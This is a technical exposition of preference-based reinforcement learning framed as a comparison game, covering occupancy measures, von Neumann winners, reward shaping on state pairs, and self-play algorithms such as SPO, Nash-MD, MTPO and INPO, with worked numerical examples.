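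Game theorists studied games with this structure before anyone applied them to preferences. In *Constrained Cost-Coupled Stochastic Games with Independent State Processes*, Altman, Avrachenkov and colleagues consider players who each control a separate random process and know only their own states and actions. The players affect each other only through costs and limits on those costs. One application is power control in wireless networks. Altman and colleagues prove that these games have an equilibrium in which each player's strategy depends only on the current state. Their setting differs in that the players minimise long-run average costs and each process must satisfy a condition that prevents it from splitting into parts it can never leave.

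### One verdict at the end or one at every step

Wang and colleagues, Swamy and colleagues, and Lang and colleagues all ask for one verdict after both trajectories are complete. Wu and colleagues ask for one at every step. Their payoff at step h is

r(s_h, a_h, s′_h, a′_h) = P([s_h, a_h] ≻ [s′_h, a′_h])

and each player tries to maximise the sum over all H steps. Each verdict compares the two conversations up to that point. As in the other versions, each policy responds only to its own conversation.

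The two sides disagree about what a rater can judge partway through a conversation. Lang and colleagues, who object to comparing single turns, warn that judging intermediate actions could introduce "destructive biases". Besides the assistant that asks for more detail, their examples include a seller who opens with a price that is far too high. A rater who sees only that turn may mark it down, although it could be part of a good strategy for raising the final price. The rater needs to see the finished conversation to know whether the seller reached that goal.

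Wu and colleagues emphasise that a single verdict on the final answer of a ten-step mathematical argument doesn't show which step was wrong. Intermediate verdicts provide more training data and help the model learn which steps were sound. They also argue that when two conversations are similar overall, the one with better early turns deserves more credit, since people usually master simple, early tasks before harder ones. The sum of verdicts can reflect this, because a mistake in the first turn remains in the text and can count against the conversation in every later verdict, while a mistake in the last turn can affect only one.

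This last argument is about what the developer should want, and it applies even if raters can judge every step perfectly. Adding up stepwise verdicts defines a different game, which may have a different equilibrium. In the three-route example, suppose raters also compare the first steps, a and b, before seeing the rest of the route. The final verdicts stay the same, and the two verdicts count equally:

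| Raters who prefer a to b after one step | Equilibrium of the stepwise game | Best rival's win rate on complete routes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Always Z | 70% |
| 40% | X 1/6, Y 1/3, Z 1/2 | 55% |
| 50% | X 1/3, Y 1/6, Z 1/2 | 50% |
| 70% | Always X | 60% |

If raters are evenly split about the first step, the equilibrium is the von Neumann winner for complete routes. If more than 60% or fewer than 30% of them prefer a, the preference about the first step outweighs the cycle and the policy stops randomising.

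If c follows a, the route loses to Z 60% of the time, and if d follows, it beats Z 70% of the time, so no percentage in the first column is the correct one. Even a rater who knows everything about the three routes cannot tell whether a is better than b without knowing what the policy will do next. This supports Lang and colleagues where later choices can change the value of earlier ones, as in negotiation. But a false step in a proof usually remains false whatever follows, so a rater can often judge it immediately. Wu and colleagues apply their method to both conversations and mathematical reasoning, and their case is stronger for mathematical reasoning.

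A developer who has stepwise verdicts but cares about complete trajectories could reward each player with the change in the verdict since the previous step, starting from one half. Suppose 70% of raters prefer a to b after one step, but only 40% prefer X to Z at the end. The player on route X receives +0.2 for the first step and −0.3 for the second. The total is −0.1, which is the final 0.4 minus one half. The intermediate verdicts always cancel, so they provide feedback at each step without changing the equilibrium. These rewards would not give early turns the extra credit that Wu and colleagues want.

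Stepwise payoffs could also reveal the hidden state. If raters generally preferred a to b, a payoff of 0.5 after the first step would show that both policies had made the same choice. Altman and colleagues don't let strategies depend on the costs that players incur, because a player could use those costs to estimate the others' states and actions. In preference learning, the training algorithm can use the verdicts to update the policy after a run, as long as the policy doesn't receive them as input during the run.

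### Which standard results still hold

An equilibrium still exists, because the minimax theorem needs a set of strategies that is closed under mixing, and the set of policies with memory of their own history meets this condition. If a player tosses a coin between two policies before starting, a single policy with memory can produce the same probabilities for every trajectory. A policy without memory can't always do this. Suppose a process has two steps with the actions left and right, and both first moves lead to the same state. A coin toss between "left twice" and "right twice" never produces one of each. A policy without memory can't match this, because its second action can't depend on its first. If it goes left half the time at each step, it produces one of each half the time.

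This is why Wang and colleagues let policies use the whole history, even though the current state is enough in an ordinary MDP with a reward. With finitely many states, actions and steps, the comparison game therefore has an equilibrium, and the value of the game is still one half. A language model needs no extra memory, since its state includes the text so far.

No-regret learning also works here, and even becomes easier to apply. A learner's *regret* is how much less it earned over many rounds than the best fixed policy in hindsight would have. If two learners play a constant-sum game and their average regret shrinks towards zero, their average behaviour approaches an equilibrium. For games with many steps, the relevant algorithms are for *adversarial MDPs*, where the transitions stay the same but an opponent can choose a new reward function each round.

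Bai and Jin explain that guarantees for adversarial-MDP algorithms don't directly cover ordinary Markov games, because in those games the opponent can influence the transitions as well as the reward. In the comparison game, the rival can't influence the transitions. When preferences depend only on the final states, Wang and colleagues therefore run a separate adversarial-MDP algorithm in each copy. After each round, a rater compares the two final states, and one learner receives a reward of 1 and the other 0. Every earlier step has zero reward. From the first learner's point of view, the rival's final state sets the reward function for that round.

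When preferences depend on the whole trajectory, a developer can use this method by including the history in the state, but the number of states grows exponentially with the number of steps. Wang and colleagues instead adapt an algorithm for partially observable Markov games. The algorithm keeps a set of plausible models of the process and the preferences, and narrows the set as data arrive.

As the navigation example showed, the game can't be solved state by state. The player doesn't know which pair of states it is in, so it can't choose the best action separately for each pair. However, Wu and colleagues show that when both policies are fixed, the usual backward equations still give the expected payoff from every pair of states, so a developer can use them to evaluate the two policies.

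Improving a policy one state at a time also works if the rival stays fixed. The developer averages each action's payoff over the states where the rival might be, then shifts probability towards the better actions. In state u, against a rival that always takes Z, action c scores 0.4 and d scores 0.7, so the policy should choose d more often. Lang and colleagues and Wu and colleagues both prove versions of a *value difference lemma*, which writes the difference between two policies' payoffs against the same rival as a sum of contributions from individual states. Local improvements therefore add up to a higher win rate against that rival. They don't guarantee an equilibrium, because the rival may change its policy in response.

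Game theorists can also restore backward induction by changing what counts as a state. *Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Asymmetric Information* (2019) does this for a general class of games where the two players observe different things. It constructs an expanded virtual game in which both players have the same information, and working backwards in that game gives the value of the original. In the navigation example, the state of such a game would have to include the probability that each player is in u, instead of the player's actual location. This probability can be any number from 0 to 1, so the game has infinitely many states even when the underlying process is tiny. Wu and colleagues get around the partial observability by writing the game in terms of occupancy measures, the probabilities with which each policy reaches each state and takes each action.

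## Occupancy measures for one policy and for two

An occupancy measure combines a policy's action probabilities with the probability of reaching each state. Payoffs are simpler to write using occupancy measures than using action probabilities. A policy's expected reward is linear in its occupancy measure, and the expected pairwise payoff between two policies is linear in each policy's occupancy measure.

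### One policy

The occupancy measure of a policy at step h is

d_h(s, a) = P(s_h = s, a_h = a)

which is the probability that the system is in state s at that step and takes action a. The travel assistant that asks half its visitors how they are travelling reaches the state "asked, walking" at the second step with probability 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. If it recommends the river path to 80% of these visitors, the occupancy of that state and action is 0.28.

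These numbers have to fit together from one step to the next. The probability of being in a state must equal the total probability of arriving there from the step before:

sum over a of d_{h+1}(s, a) = sum over s′ and a′ of d_h(s′, a′) · P(s | s′, a′)

At the first step, the sum for each state must equal the probability of starting there, and no occupancy can be negative. These conditions are the *flow constraints*. Every policy satisfies them, and any numbers that satisfy them come from some policy, which we can recover by division:

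π_h(a | s) = d_h(s, a) / sum over b of d_h(s, b)

If the policy never reaches s, the denominator is zero and any choice in s will do.

The flow constraints are linear, so a weighted average of two occupancy measures also satisfies them, and the set of occupancy measures is therefore convex. In the three-route example, the occupancies of a and b sum to one, those of c and d in state u sum to the occupancy of a, and the occupancy of e equals that of b. The final-step occupancies of c, d and e can be any three non-negative numbers that sum to one, so the possible policies form a triangle with the routes X, Y and Z at its corners.

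If there is a reward, the expected return of a policy is

J(π) = sum over h, s and a of d_h(s, a) · r_h(s, a)

The expected return is the inner product of the reward and the occupancy measure, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Suppose the reward is 3 for c, 2 for e and 0 for everything else. A policy with final-step occupancies of 1/3 for c, 1/6 for d and 1/2 for e has an expected return of 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. A policy that always takes X has an expected return of 3.

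A linear score on a flat-sided set always has a maximum at a corner. The corners of the set of occupancy measures correspond to policies that don't randomise, so an ordinary MDP always has a best policy that doesn't randomise.

For a process with no last step, *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues, 2026) defines the occupancy measure as the long-run share of time that the system spends in each state taking each action. The flow constraints then require that the system enters each state as often as it leaves it. The paper's results assume that the process is *unichain*, which means that under any fixed, non-random policy the system ends up in a single set of states that it keeps revisiting. In such a process, if a policy with memory has a long-run occupancy measure, some policy without memory has the same one.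 A developer who scores policies by their occupancies can therefore consider only policies without memory.

If the transition probabilities are unknown, the constraints can be written without them. *Fully Online Decentralized Learning in Stochastic Games with Unknown Independent Chains* (2026) does this by tracking the share of time in which the system is in state s, takes action a and moves to state s′. These shares must sum to one, and the flow into each state must equal the flow out of it. Dividing the share for (s, a, s′) by the total share for (s, a) gives the transition probability.

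### Two policies

For two players, Wu and colleagues define the *pair occupancy measure* as the joint probability, at each step, of both players' states and actions:

D_h(s, a, s′, a′) = P(s_h = s, a_h = a, s′_h = s′, a′_h = a′)

Both players begin in the same state s₁, such as the same prompt. From then on their copies of the process run independently, so given s₁ the joint probability is a product:

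D_h(s, a, s′, a′ | s₁) = d_h(s, a | s₁) · d′_h(s′, a′ | s₁)

where d belongs to the first player and d′ to the rival.

This product of occupancies is correct only for a given starting state. Suppose half of all visitors ask for the harbour and half for the museum. The two players always answer the same visitor, so each matching pair of prompts has probability one half and the mismatched pairs have probability zero. Multiplying the occupancies averaged over all visitors would give each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter, so half the weight would fall on comparisons between a route to the harbour and a route to the museum.

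These comparisons can distort the win rate. Suppose the first policy wins 80% of the time on either prompt, and raters who see mismatched answers always choose the one about the museum. Each policy then wins half of the mismatched pairs, so the calculated win rate is the average of 80% and 50%, or 65%.

Wu and colleagues avoid this by keeping a separate occupancy measure, with its own flow constraints, for each starting state. The expected payoff is then the average over s₁ of

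sum over h, s, a, s′ and a′ of d_h(s, a | s₁) · r(s, a, s′, a′) · d′_h(s′, a′ | s₁)

When each state contains the whole conversation, only one prompt can lead to it, so these measures give a single policy that depends only on the current state. If two starting states can lead to the same later state, the recovered policy may also have to depend on the starting state.

The expected payoff is *bilinear*, meaning it is linear in each player's occupancies when the other player's are fixed. *Learning Stationary Nash Equilibrium Policies in n-Player Stochastic Games with Independent Chains* (2022) also writes payoffs in terms of occupancies, because the independence of the players' processes makes the expression simpler than one in action probabilities. For preferences, this approach also works when the rival is hidden, because each player's occupancies involve only that player's own states.

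Against a fixed rival, bilinearity turns the pairwise payoff into an ordinary reward, equal to each action's average payoff over the rival's states and actions. A developer can then use any standard reinforcement learning method to find the best response. But each rival produces a different reward, so the general preference model has no single reward for the whole problem. In the three-route example, the best route depends on which route the rival takes. Against the von Neumann winner, all three routes have the same average payoff, so that reward can't be used to choose among them.

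### When the game reduces to a reward

In one case the rival makes no difference. Suppose the payoff at each step is one half plus a difference in reward:

r(s, a, s′, a′) = 1/2 + g(s, a) − g(s′, a′)

Each player's occupancies sum to one at every step. Substituting this payoff into the bilinear form therefore gives

H/2 + J(π) − J(π′)

where J is the expected return under g. The rival's policy changes the total by the same amount whatever the first player does, so the first player should simply maximise J. The game has become ordinary optimisation.

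Colaço Carr and colleagues use this to show that their two-player problem, the *Markov decision contest*, includes every MDP with a reward as a special case. They measure preferences by margins, with zero for a tie, and a margin is a reward difference only if margins add up:

margin(x, z) = margin(x, y) + margin(y, z)

In the three-route example, X beats Y by 0.3 and Y beats Z by 0.2, so X would have to beat Z by 0.5, but it loses by 0.1.

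The same distinction appears in the theory of choice between lotteries. In 1982 Peter Fishburn characterised the preferences that an antisymmetric bilinear function can represent. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (2017) notes that adding the independence axiom reduces this function to the difference between the two lotteries' ordinary utilities. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one does not change which is preferred. It combines the consistency and convexity conditions described earlier.

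The three-route preferences violate independence. People prefer Y to Z 70% of the time. Now let one policy take Y or X with equal probability, and another take Z or X with equal probability. The first policy's win rate is the average of four comparisons, Y against Z, Y against X, X against Z and X against X:

(0.7 + 0.2 + 0.4 + 0.5) / 4 = 0.45

Adding the same share of X to both sides has reversed the preference.

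The Bradley-Terry model doesn't give this reduction, even though it contains a reward, because its logistic link is nonlinear in the reward difference. With rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the best option beats the middle one by a margin of 0.231, and the middle one beats the worst by the same margin. The best option beats the worst by only 0.381, less than the 0.462 that those two margins add up to.

The best response can therefore depend on the rival even when everyone agrees on the rewards. For example, a safe action that always earns 1 and a gamble that earns 0 or 2 with equal probability both have an expected reward of 1.

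| Rival's reward | Win rate of the safe action | Win rate of the gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 69% |
| 2 | 27% | 31% |

The safe action is better against the weak rival, and the gamble is better against the strong one, because a player who is probably going to lose benefits from taking a risk.

If the payoff is the log-odds, the nonlinearity disappears and the game reduces to a reward. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* proves a more general result for single replies. Whenever the payoff is a function of one reply plus a function of the other, the penalised Nash equilibrium and the paper's Markov chain method both give the RLHF policy.

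### Solving for occupancies

When the navigation app chose its first and second actions separately, each choice depended on the other, so the reasoning was circular. Occupancies avoid this problem because they describe both choices at once. The von Neumann winner has final-step occupancies of 1/3 for c, 1/6 for d and 1/2 for e. The division rule turns these into the policy found earlier, which plays a with probability 1/2 and, after a, plays c with probability (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3.

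If both players use this policy, the pair occupancy measure at the final step is:

| | Rival takes X | Rival takes Y | Rival takes Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Player takes X** | 1/9 | 1/18 | 1/6 |
| **Player takes Y** | 1/18 | 1/36 | 1/12 |
| **Player takes Z** | 1/6 | 1/12 | 1/4 |

Multiplying each entry by the matching preference probability and adding the results gives one half. This solution lies strictly inside the triangle of possible policies, whereas a reward always has a maximum at a corner. Solving the game requires a randomised policy because the payoff is not a single linear score.

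Flow constraints also make larger games easier to solve exactly. The usual linear program for a constant-sum game has one condition for each of the rival's non-random policies. A process with ten states and ten actions has ten billion such policies, even counting only those that always choose the same action in a given state. Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid listing them. Once the first player's occupancies are fixed, the rival faces an ordinary MDP. By linear programming duality, that MDP's solution can be expressed with one condition for each state and action and one extra unknown for each state.

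For ten states and ten actions, Colaço Carr and colleagues' program has 111 unknowns and 211 constraints, while the program for an MDP with a reward has 100 unknowns and 111 constraints. Both problems can be solved in time polynomial in the number of states and actions. Colaço Carr and colleagues find this surprising, since their problem is strictly more general.

I think this is the best evidence that cyclic preferences needn't make planning much harder. But the theorem assumes that the process is unichain, that the developer already knows the transitions and the preferences, and that raters judge state-action pairs instead of whole trajectories. The program also becomes impractical when there are too many states to list.

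### Averaging policies

Many methods for solving games produce a sequence of policies that never converges, and only the average of the sequence approaches an equilibrium. The developer has to average the policies' occupancy measures, because averaging their action probabilities can give a different policy.

Suppose the navigation app trains for six rounds. It takes X in two of them, Y in one and Z in three. In the three rounds where it takes Z, it never visits u, but its policy still specifies an action there, which happens to be d. Averaging the action probabilities over the six rounds gives action a probability 1/2, which is right. At u, however, it gives c a probability of only 1/3, because the policy specified c in just two of the six rounds.

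| What the developer averages | X | Y | Z | Best rival's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancies | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 50% |
| Action probabilities | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 55% |

The average of the occupancies is the von Neumann winner. The other average is worse because it gives full weight to instructions the app never used.

The correct rule weights each round's action probabilities in a state by how often that round's policy reached the state:

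average π_h(a | s) = sum over rounds of d_h(s, a) / sum over rounds of d_h(s)

where d_h(s) is the probability of being in s at step h. In the example, the app reached u in three rounds and chose c in two of them, which gives two thirds.

Wu and colleagues prove by induction that this policy has exactly the average occupancies. This holds at the first step by construction. If it holds at one step, the policy reaches every state at the next step with the average probability, because the transition rule is the same in every round. The division rule then gives the average probability for each action. Since the payoff is linear in occupancies, the new policy's win rate against any fixed rival equals the average win rate across the rounds.

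Nobody can compute these sums over all states for a neural network. Colaço Carr and colleagues show that the same average policy maximises the expected log probability of actions, with states and actions drawn from the average occupancy measure. A developer can therefore store samples from every round and train a new network to imitate them. Each policy contributes few samples from states it rarely visited, so it automatically gets little weight there.

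The developer could also store all the policies and pick one at random at the start of each conversation. This gives the same win rates, but for large language models it means keeping many copies of the network.

### Which payoffs are equivalent

Two different rewards can rank every policy in the same order, and then it doesn't matter which one a developer uses. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that numerical distance is a poor test for this, because two rewards can be arbitrarily far apart and still rank every pair of policies the same way, or be very close and rank every pair in opposite orders. For example, rewards of 0.001 and −0.001 for the same action are nearly equal but lead to opposite behaviour.

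The best-known way to change a reward without changing the ranking is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. The developer picks any function Φ of the state, the potential, and adds

γΦ(next s) − Φ(s)

to the reward for each move, where γ is the discount factor. When later rewards count in full, γ is 1. If the potential of state u is 5 and all the others are 0, the app earns 5 extra points for choosing a and loses 5 when it then chooses c or d. The total for each route stays the same. In longer processes all the intermediate potentials cancel in the same way, leaving only the potential at the end minus the potential at the start.

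The potential must be zero when the process ends. Otherwise a policy could gain by finishing in a state with a high potential.

Shaping can speed up learning without changing which policies are best. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, give the example of soccer, where the only natural reward comes after a goal and a learner can't easily tell which earlier moves led to it. They prove that shaping also leaves the Nash equilibria of Markov games unchanged, even when each player has a different potential. Other additions to the reward may change the equilibria for some transitions and rewards.

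In their games, the potential depends on a state that all the players share. In the comparison game, the shared state is the pair (s, s′), which neither player fully observes. But the cancellation doesn't depend on what the players observe, so the same argument applies to pairs. The following derivation extends their result and does not appear in their paper.

Let Ψ be a potential on pairs of states that is antisymmetric, so that Ψ(s, s′) = −Ψ(s′, s), and zero after the last step. Add its expected change to the pairwise payoff at every step:

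new r(s, a, s′, a′) = r(s, a, s′, a′) + expected Ψ(next s, next s′) − Ψ(s, s′)

This leaves the comparison of any two policies unchanged, for the following reasons:

- When we add up the steps and average over trajectories, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels.
- The potential after the last step is zero by definition.
- Both players start in the same state s₁, and antisymmetry requires Ψ(s₁, s₁) = −Ψ(s₁, s₁), so the starting potential is also zero.

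The expected total payoff is therefore unchanged for every pair of policies. This preserves the equilibria and also every policy's exploitability. The added term changes sign when the players swap places, so the two payoffs still sum to the same total.

The stepwise feedback from the previous section, which rewards changes in the verdict, is an example. Its Ψ(u, v) is the margin by which raters prefer a to b after one step. Adding this margin without subtracting it at the next step would give a bonus for choosing a. Wu and colleagues' stepwise payoff includes such a bonus, which is why it can lead to a different equilibrium.

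Ordinary shaping is the special case where Ψ(s, s′) = Φ(s) − Φ(s′). Potentials on pairs allow many more changes. If a step has ten possible states, Ψ has 45 free numbers at that step, whereas Φ(s) − Φ(s′) has nine, the same counts as for preferences and rewards over ten trajectories. Two pairwise payoffs can therefore differ greatly, and even contain different cycles in their intermediate comparisons, without changing which policies win.

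A developer comparing two stepwise preference models should therefore check whether they give different win rates between policies, not just how far apart their predictions are. However, a shaped payoff may fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and then it can no longer be the probability that a rater prefers one side.

Some additions to the players' rewards change the solution of a game, even when they look helpful. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives the example of the prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by betraying the other, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. If each player receives the sum of both rewards, cooperation becomes the only equilibrium. This is the solution to a different game, even if the designer likes it. In the comparison game, the two payoffs always sum to one, so the same change would give every pair of policies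 the same score and leave nothing to optimize.

The derivation doesn't show that potentials on pairs are the only harmless additions. Lu and colleagues' converse doesn't show this either, because it allows any transitions and rewards, while the comparison game requires two independent copies of one process and payoffs that sum to a constant. Most of the theory of equivalent rewards covers a single decision-maker who sees the whole state, and extending it to Markov games is still an open problem.

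### Payoffs on whole trajectories

The bilinear form adds up payoffs that each compare the players at a single step, but some preferences about whole trajectories don't have this structure. In the left-right process from the previous section, where both first moves lead to the same state, suppose one policy tosses a coin to choose its first move and then repeats that move, while another tosses a new coin at each step. Raters who dislike routes that change direction will prefer the first policy, since half the routes from the second change direction. The two policies have identical occupancy measures, so no function of those measures can capture this preference.

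The solution is to define the state as the whole history. Going left and going right then lead to different states, so the two policies have different occupancies. The final-step occupancy of a history and last action is the probability of that trajectory, and the bilinear form becomes the win rate M[π, π′]. The three-route example didn't need this change because each final action already belongs to only one route, and conversations don't need it either. In other cases, the change makes the number of states grow exponentially with the number of steps.

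A similar limit applies to rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) gives conditions under which a preference between distributions over histories can come from a reward that depends on only one transition at a time. The usual axioms of expected utility aren't enough, so the paper adds the axiom that placing the same transition before two different histories may change the strength of the preference between them only by a factor that depends on that transition. The raters who dislike changing direction violate this axiom. After a first step left they prefer to go left again, and after a first step right they prefer to go right again, so the first step can reverse the preference instead of scaling it.

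Game theorists know the version with histories as the *sequence form* of an extensive game, a game written as a tree of moves. In the sequence form, a player gives a weight to each sequence of their own actions and observations. The weights obey a kind of flow constraint, in which the weights of all the ways to continue a sequence must sum to the weight of that sequence. The expected payoff is bilinear in the two players' weights, so linear programming can solve a constant-sum game in this form as long as the players never forget what they did or saw.

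An occupancy is a sequence-form weight multiplied by the probability of the chance events. The trajectory "question, walking, river path" from the first section has a weight of 0.5, which includes only the assistant's own choices. Multiplying by the 70% chance that the visitor is walking gives its occupancy, 0.35. The sequence form puts that 70% in the payoff table instead. In the three-route example nothing happens by chance, so the weights and occupancies are the same.

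The sequence form reduces the number of weights most when a player must plan for many possible observations. Suppose the assistant always asks its question, visitors give one of ten answers, and the assistant has ten possible replies to each. A complete plan specifies a reply to every answer, so there are ten billion plans that don't randomise, each of which would need its own weight. The sequence form needs only 100 weights for the replies, ten for each answer.

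Even so, a language model has far too many possible sequences to list. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible replies of 100 tokens, so a developer has to estimate their occupancies from samples of the model's behaviour.

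## Finding the equilibrium by self-play

Linear programming can solve a comparison game only if its states fit in a table. For a language model, developers use repeated play instead. The policy produces behaviour, a preference model compares it with an opponent's, and an update makes the winning behaviour more likely. The opponent learns in the same way.

### Regret and the average policy

Suppose a learner plays policies π₁, π₂ and so on against rivals ρ₁, ρ₂ and so on. Its regret after T rounds, the shortfall against the best fixed policy, is

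Reg(T) = max over π of (M[π, ρ₁] + … + M[π, ρ_T]) − (M[π₁, ρ₁] + … + M[π_T, ρ_T])

A *no-regret* algorithm makes Reg(T)/T shrink to zero whatever the rivals do, even if they react to the learner.

Now let two no-regret learners play each other. Let v be the first learner's average win rate, and let π̄ and ρ̄ be the averages of the two learners' policies. The payoff is linear in each policy, so a fixed policy's average result over the rounds equals its result against the rival's average policy. This gives two facts:

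- No policy wins more than v + Reg₁(T)/T against ρ̄, because the first learner would otherwise have more regret.
- No rival holds π̄ below v − Reg₂(T)/T, because the second learner would otherwise have more regret.

Against itself, ρ̄ wins exactly half the time, so applying the first fact to that matchup shows that v is at least 1/2 − Reg₁(T)/T. Therefore π̄ beats every rival with probability at least 1/2 − (Reg₁(T) + Reg₂(T))/T, and its exploitability shrinks to zero as T grows.

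### Why one learner is enough

Training two large models against each other takes twice the memory and is often unstable. Swamy and colleagues prove that the second learner is unnecessary. If both learners start with the same policy and use the same algorithm, each faces a copy of itself in the first round. Because the game is symmetric, both receive the same payoffs and make the same update, so their policies are still identical in the second round. By induction they remain identical in every round, so one learner can play both sides.

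They prove in Theorem 2.3 that if a no-regret algorithm scores every option by its win rate against the current policy, the average of its first T policies is a 2Reg(T)/T-approximate von Neumann winner. The factor of 2 comes from adding both players' regrets, which are measured on the −1-to-1 scale.

There is also a direct proof. A policy wins exactly half the time against itself, so the learner's total after T rounds is always T/2. By the definition of regret, no fixed policy could have won more than T/2 + Reg(T) over the same rounds, so no policy can beat the average policy more than 1/2 + Reg(T)/T of the time.

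The theorem assumes that the learner sees the exact win rate of every option. Swamy and colleagues extend it to a learner that sees only one comparison per round.

### Why play circles the equilibrium

The best-known no-regret algorithm is *exponential weights*, also called Hedge or multiplicative weights. On the −1-to-1 scale, its self-play update is

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) · exp(η · (2M[y, π_t] − 1))

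where η is the step size. Options that beat the current policy become more likely, and options that lose to it become less likely.

In the three-route example, suppose the app starts by showing each route a third of the time. Against this policy, X scores (0 + 0.6 − 0.2)/3 = 0.133, while Y and Z each score −0.067. With η = 1, the update multiplies X's share by 1.143 and the other two by 0.936. After rescaling, the new policy is (0.379, 0.310, 0.310).

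The equilibrium is (0.333, 0.167, 0.5), so this update has moved X and Z the wrong way. The algorithm is responding to the current policy, and against that policy X really is the best route. Further updates with the same step size give:

| Updates | X | Y | Z | Best rival | Its win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | X | 56.7% |
| 7 | 57.6% | 10.7% | 31.7% | Z | 53.6% |
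| 23 | 15.4% | 8.2% | 76.4% | Y | 60.7% |
| 34 | 20.5% | 49.2% | 30.3% | X | 61.7% |
| Average of the first 36 policies | 31.6% | 17.5% | 50.8% | Y | 50.7% |

When X is common, Z scores best. Once Z is common, Y scores best, and once Y is common, X scores best again. One loop takes about 36 updates and ends further from the equilibrium than it began.

The drift outwards isn't an accident of these numbers. Measure the distance by the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current policy. An update changes this distance by

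log(average of exp(η · score) under π_t) − η · (average score under the equilibrium)

The second term is zero here, because the equilibrium ties with every policy. The first term can't be negative, because the current policy's average score against itself is zero and the exponential function is convex. Each update therefore leaves the distance the same or increases it. A smaller step size slows the increase but never makes the distance shrink.

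The average policy does well for a related reason. Apart from the rescaling, a route's log probability after T updates is its starting value plus η times the sum of its scores. That sum equals T times the route's score against the average policy. After 36 updates the routes' shares still differ only moderately, so no route can score much better than the others against the average policy.

The developer must match the step size to the number of rounds to guarantee an approximate equilibrium for any preferences. On this scale, exponential weights has a regret of at most log|A|/η + ηT/2, where |A| is the number of options, η is the step size and T is the number of rounds. With three routes, 10,000 rounds and the step size that minimizes this bound, about 0.015, no rival beats the average more than about 50.7% of the time.

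A developer who trains this way should deploy the average of the policies from training, not the last policy. Averaging is awkward for large language models, so researchers look for algorithms with *last-iterate convergence*, where the last policy approaches the equilibrium.

### A reward that changes with the policy

Swamy and colleagues' own algorithm, Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO), turns the win rate into a reward for ordinary reinforcement learning:

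1. Sample several trajectories from the current policy.
2. Ask the preference model to compare them.
3. Give each trajectory its win rate against the others as its reward.
4. Take a reinforcement learning step, then repeat with the new policy.

The algorithm looks like RLHF, except that the reward changes as the policy changes. In the three-route example, X has the highest reward at first, and Z has it after seven updates.

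The theoretical version keeps a separate exponential-weights learner at every possible history. After T rounds, its average policy is an 8H√(log|A|/T)-approximate von Neumann winner, where |A| is now the number of actions at each step. This bound assumes a finite set of actions and exact expected win rates. With ten actions and ten steps, guaranteeing a gap of 0.1 on the scale Swamy and colleagues use takes about 1.5 million rounds.

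The gap provably shrinks faster in the easy case where one policy beats every other by more than some margin Δ and no other pair differs by more than Δ. It then shrinks in proportion to |Π|/(ΔT), where |Π| is the number of policies. This improves the rate from 1/√T to 1/T, but |Π| is enormous for any realistic network.

Unlike the theoretical version, the practical version compares each new trajectory with a queue of 10 to 100 recent ones, splits the reward equally across the steps, and returns whichever policy did best in validation. The equal split doesn't change which policies are best. The queue works only when every trajectory starts from the same situation. A language model answers many prompts, so it has to produce at least two replies to each one to compare.

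### How a KL penalty stops the circling

With the KL penalty described earlier, the game has exactly one equilibrium, and each update also pulls the policy towards the reference policy. Munos and colleagues use this in Nash-MD, where "MD" stands for mirror descent, a family of algorithms that includes exponential weights. Each round has two steps:

1. Mix the current policy with the reference policy: π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) · π_ref(y)^(ηβ).
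2. Update the mixture by its own payoffs: π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) · exp(η · M[y, π_mix]).

Here β is again the strength of the penalty. The learner plays against the mixture, so it doesn't need to store its past policies.

If D_t is the KL divergence from the penalised equilibrium to the policy in round t, Munos and colleagues prove that

D_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ηβ) · D_t + 2η²

The first term pulls the policy towards the equilibrium. The second accounts for the drift away from it under exponential weights, which depends on the square of the step size. If the step size shrinks as 2/(β(t + 2)), the pull outweighs the drift and D_T is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). This bound applies to the last policy, but only for a finite set of replies and exact win rates.

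The bound gets worse quickly as the penalty weakens. Bringing D_T below 0.001 takes up to 800,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 80 million at β = 0.01.

*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback*, by Shani, Lang and colleagues, extends this approach to whole conversations with Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO). In each state, MTPO sets the new policy's probability of an action in proportion to the product of the reference policy's probability raised to the power ηβ, the current policy's probability raised to the power 1 − ηβ, and the exponential of η times the action's long-term value. This value accounts for the rest of the conversation, including future penalties, and is measured against a rival policy that starts from the beginning of the conversation. The rival is the current policy in MTPO and the mixture policy in its variant MTPO-τ, as in Nash-MD.

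Shani and colleagues prove that the last policy's divergence from the penalised equilibrium is at most

32HQ² / (β²(t + 1)), where Q ≤ max(4βH · log(1/μ_min), 1)

Here μ_min is the smallest non-zero probability that the reference policy gives to any action. When the first term in the maximum is larger, β cancels and the bound becomes 512H³ · log²(1/μ_min)/(t + 1).

This bound is far too large to be useful for language models. If a turn can be any of 10⁴⁷⁰ replies and the reference policy gives each a nonzero probability, log(1/μ_min) is at least 1,082. With ten turns, the bound takes about 600 billion updates to fall below 1. The theorem shows that MTPO converges, but developers can't use it to decide when to stop training.

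*Iterative Nash Policy Optimization* (2024) also has a last-iterate guarantee for the penalised game, with an error of order 1/T. Its method, INPO, avoids having to estimate win rates. The current policy produces two replies, the preference model picks a winner, and training minimises the average of

(log[π(winner)/π(loser)] − ηβ · log[π_ref(winner)/π_ref(loser)] − (1 − ηβ) · log[π_t(winner)/π_t(loser)] − η/2)²

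If reply y beats y′ with probability M[y, y′], the last term has mean η(M[y, y′] − 1/2) over repeated comparisons. The least-squares fit then averages over the opposing replies, so it scores each reply by its win rate against the current policy. Exactly minimising the loss therefore gives the mirror-descent update.

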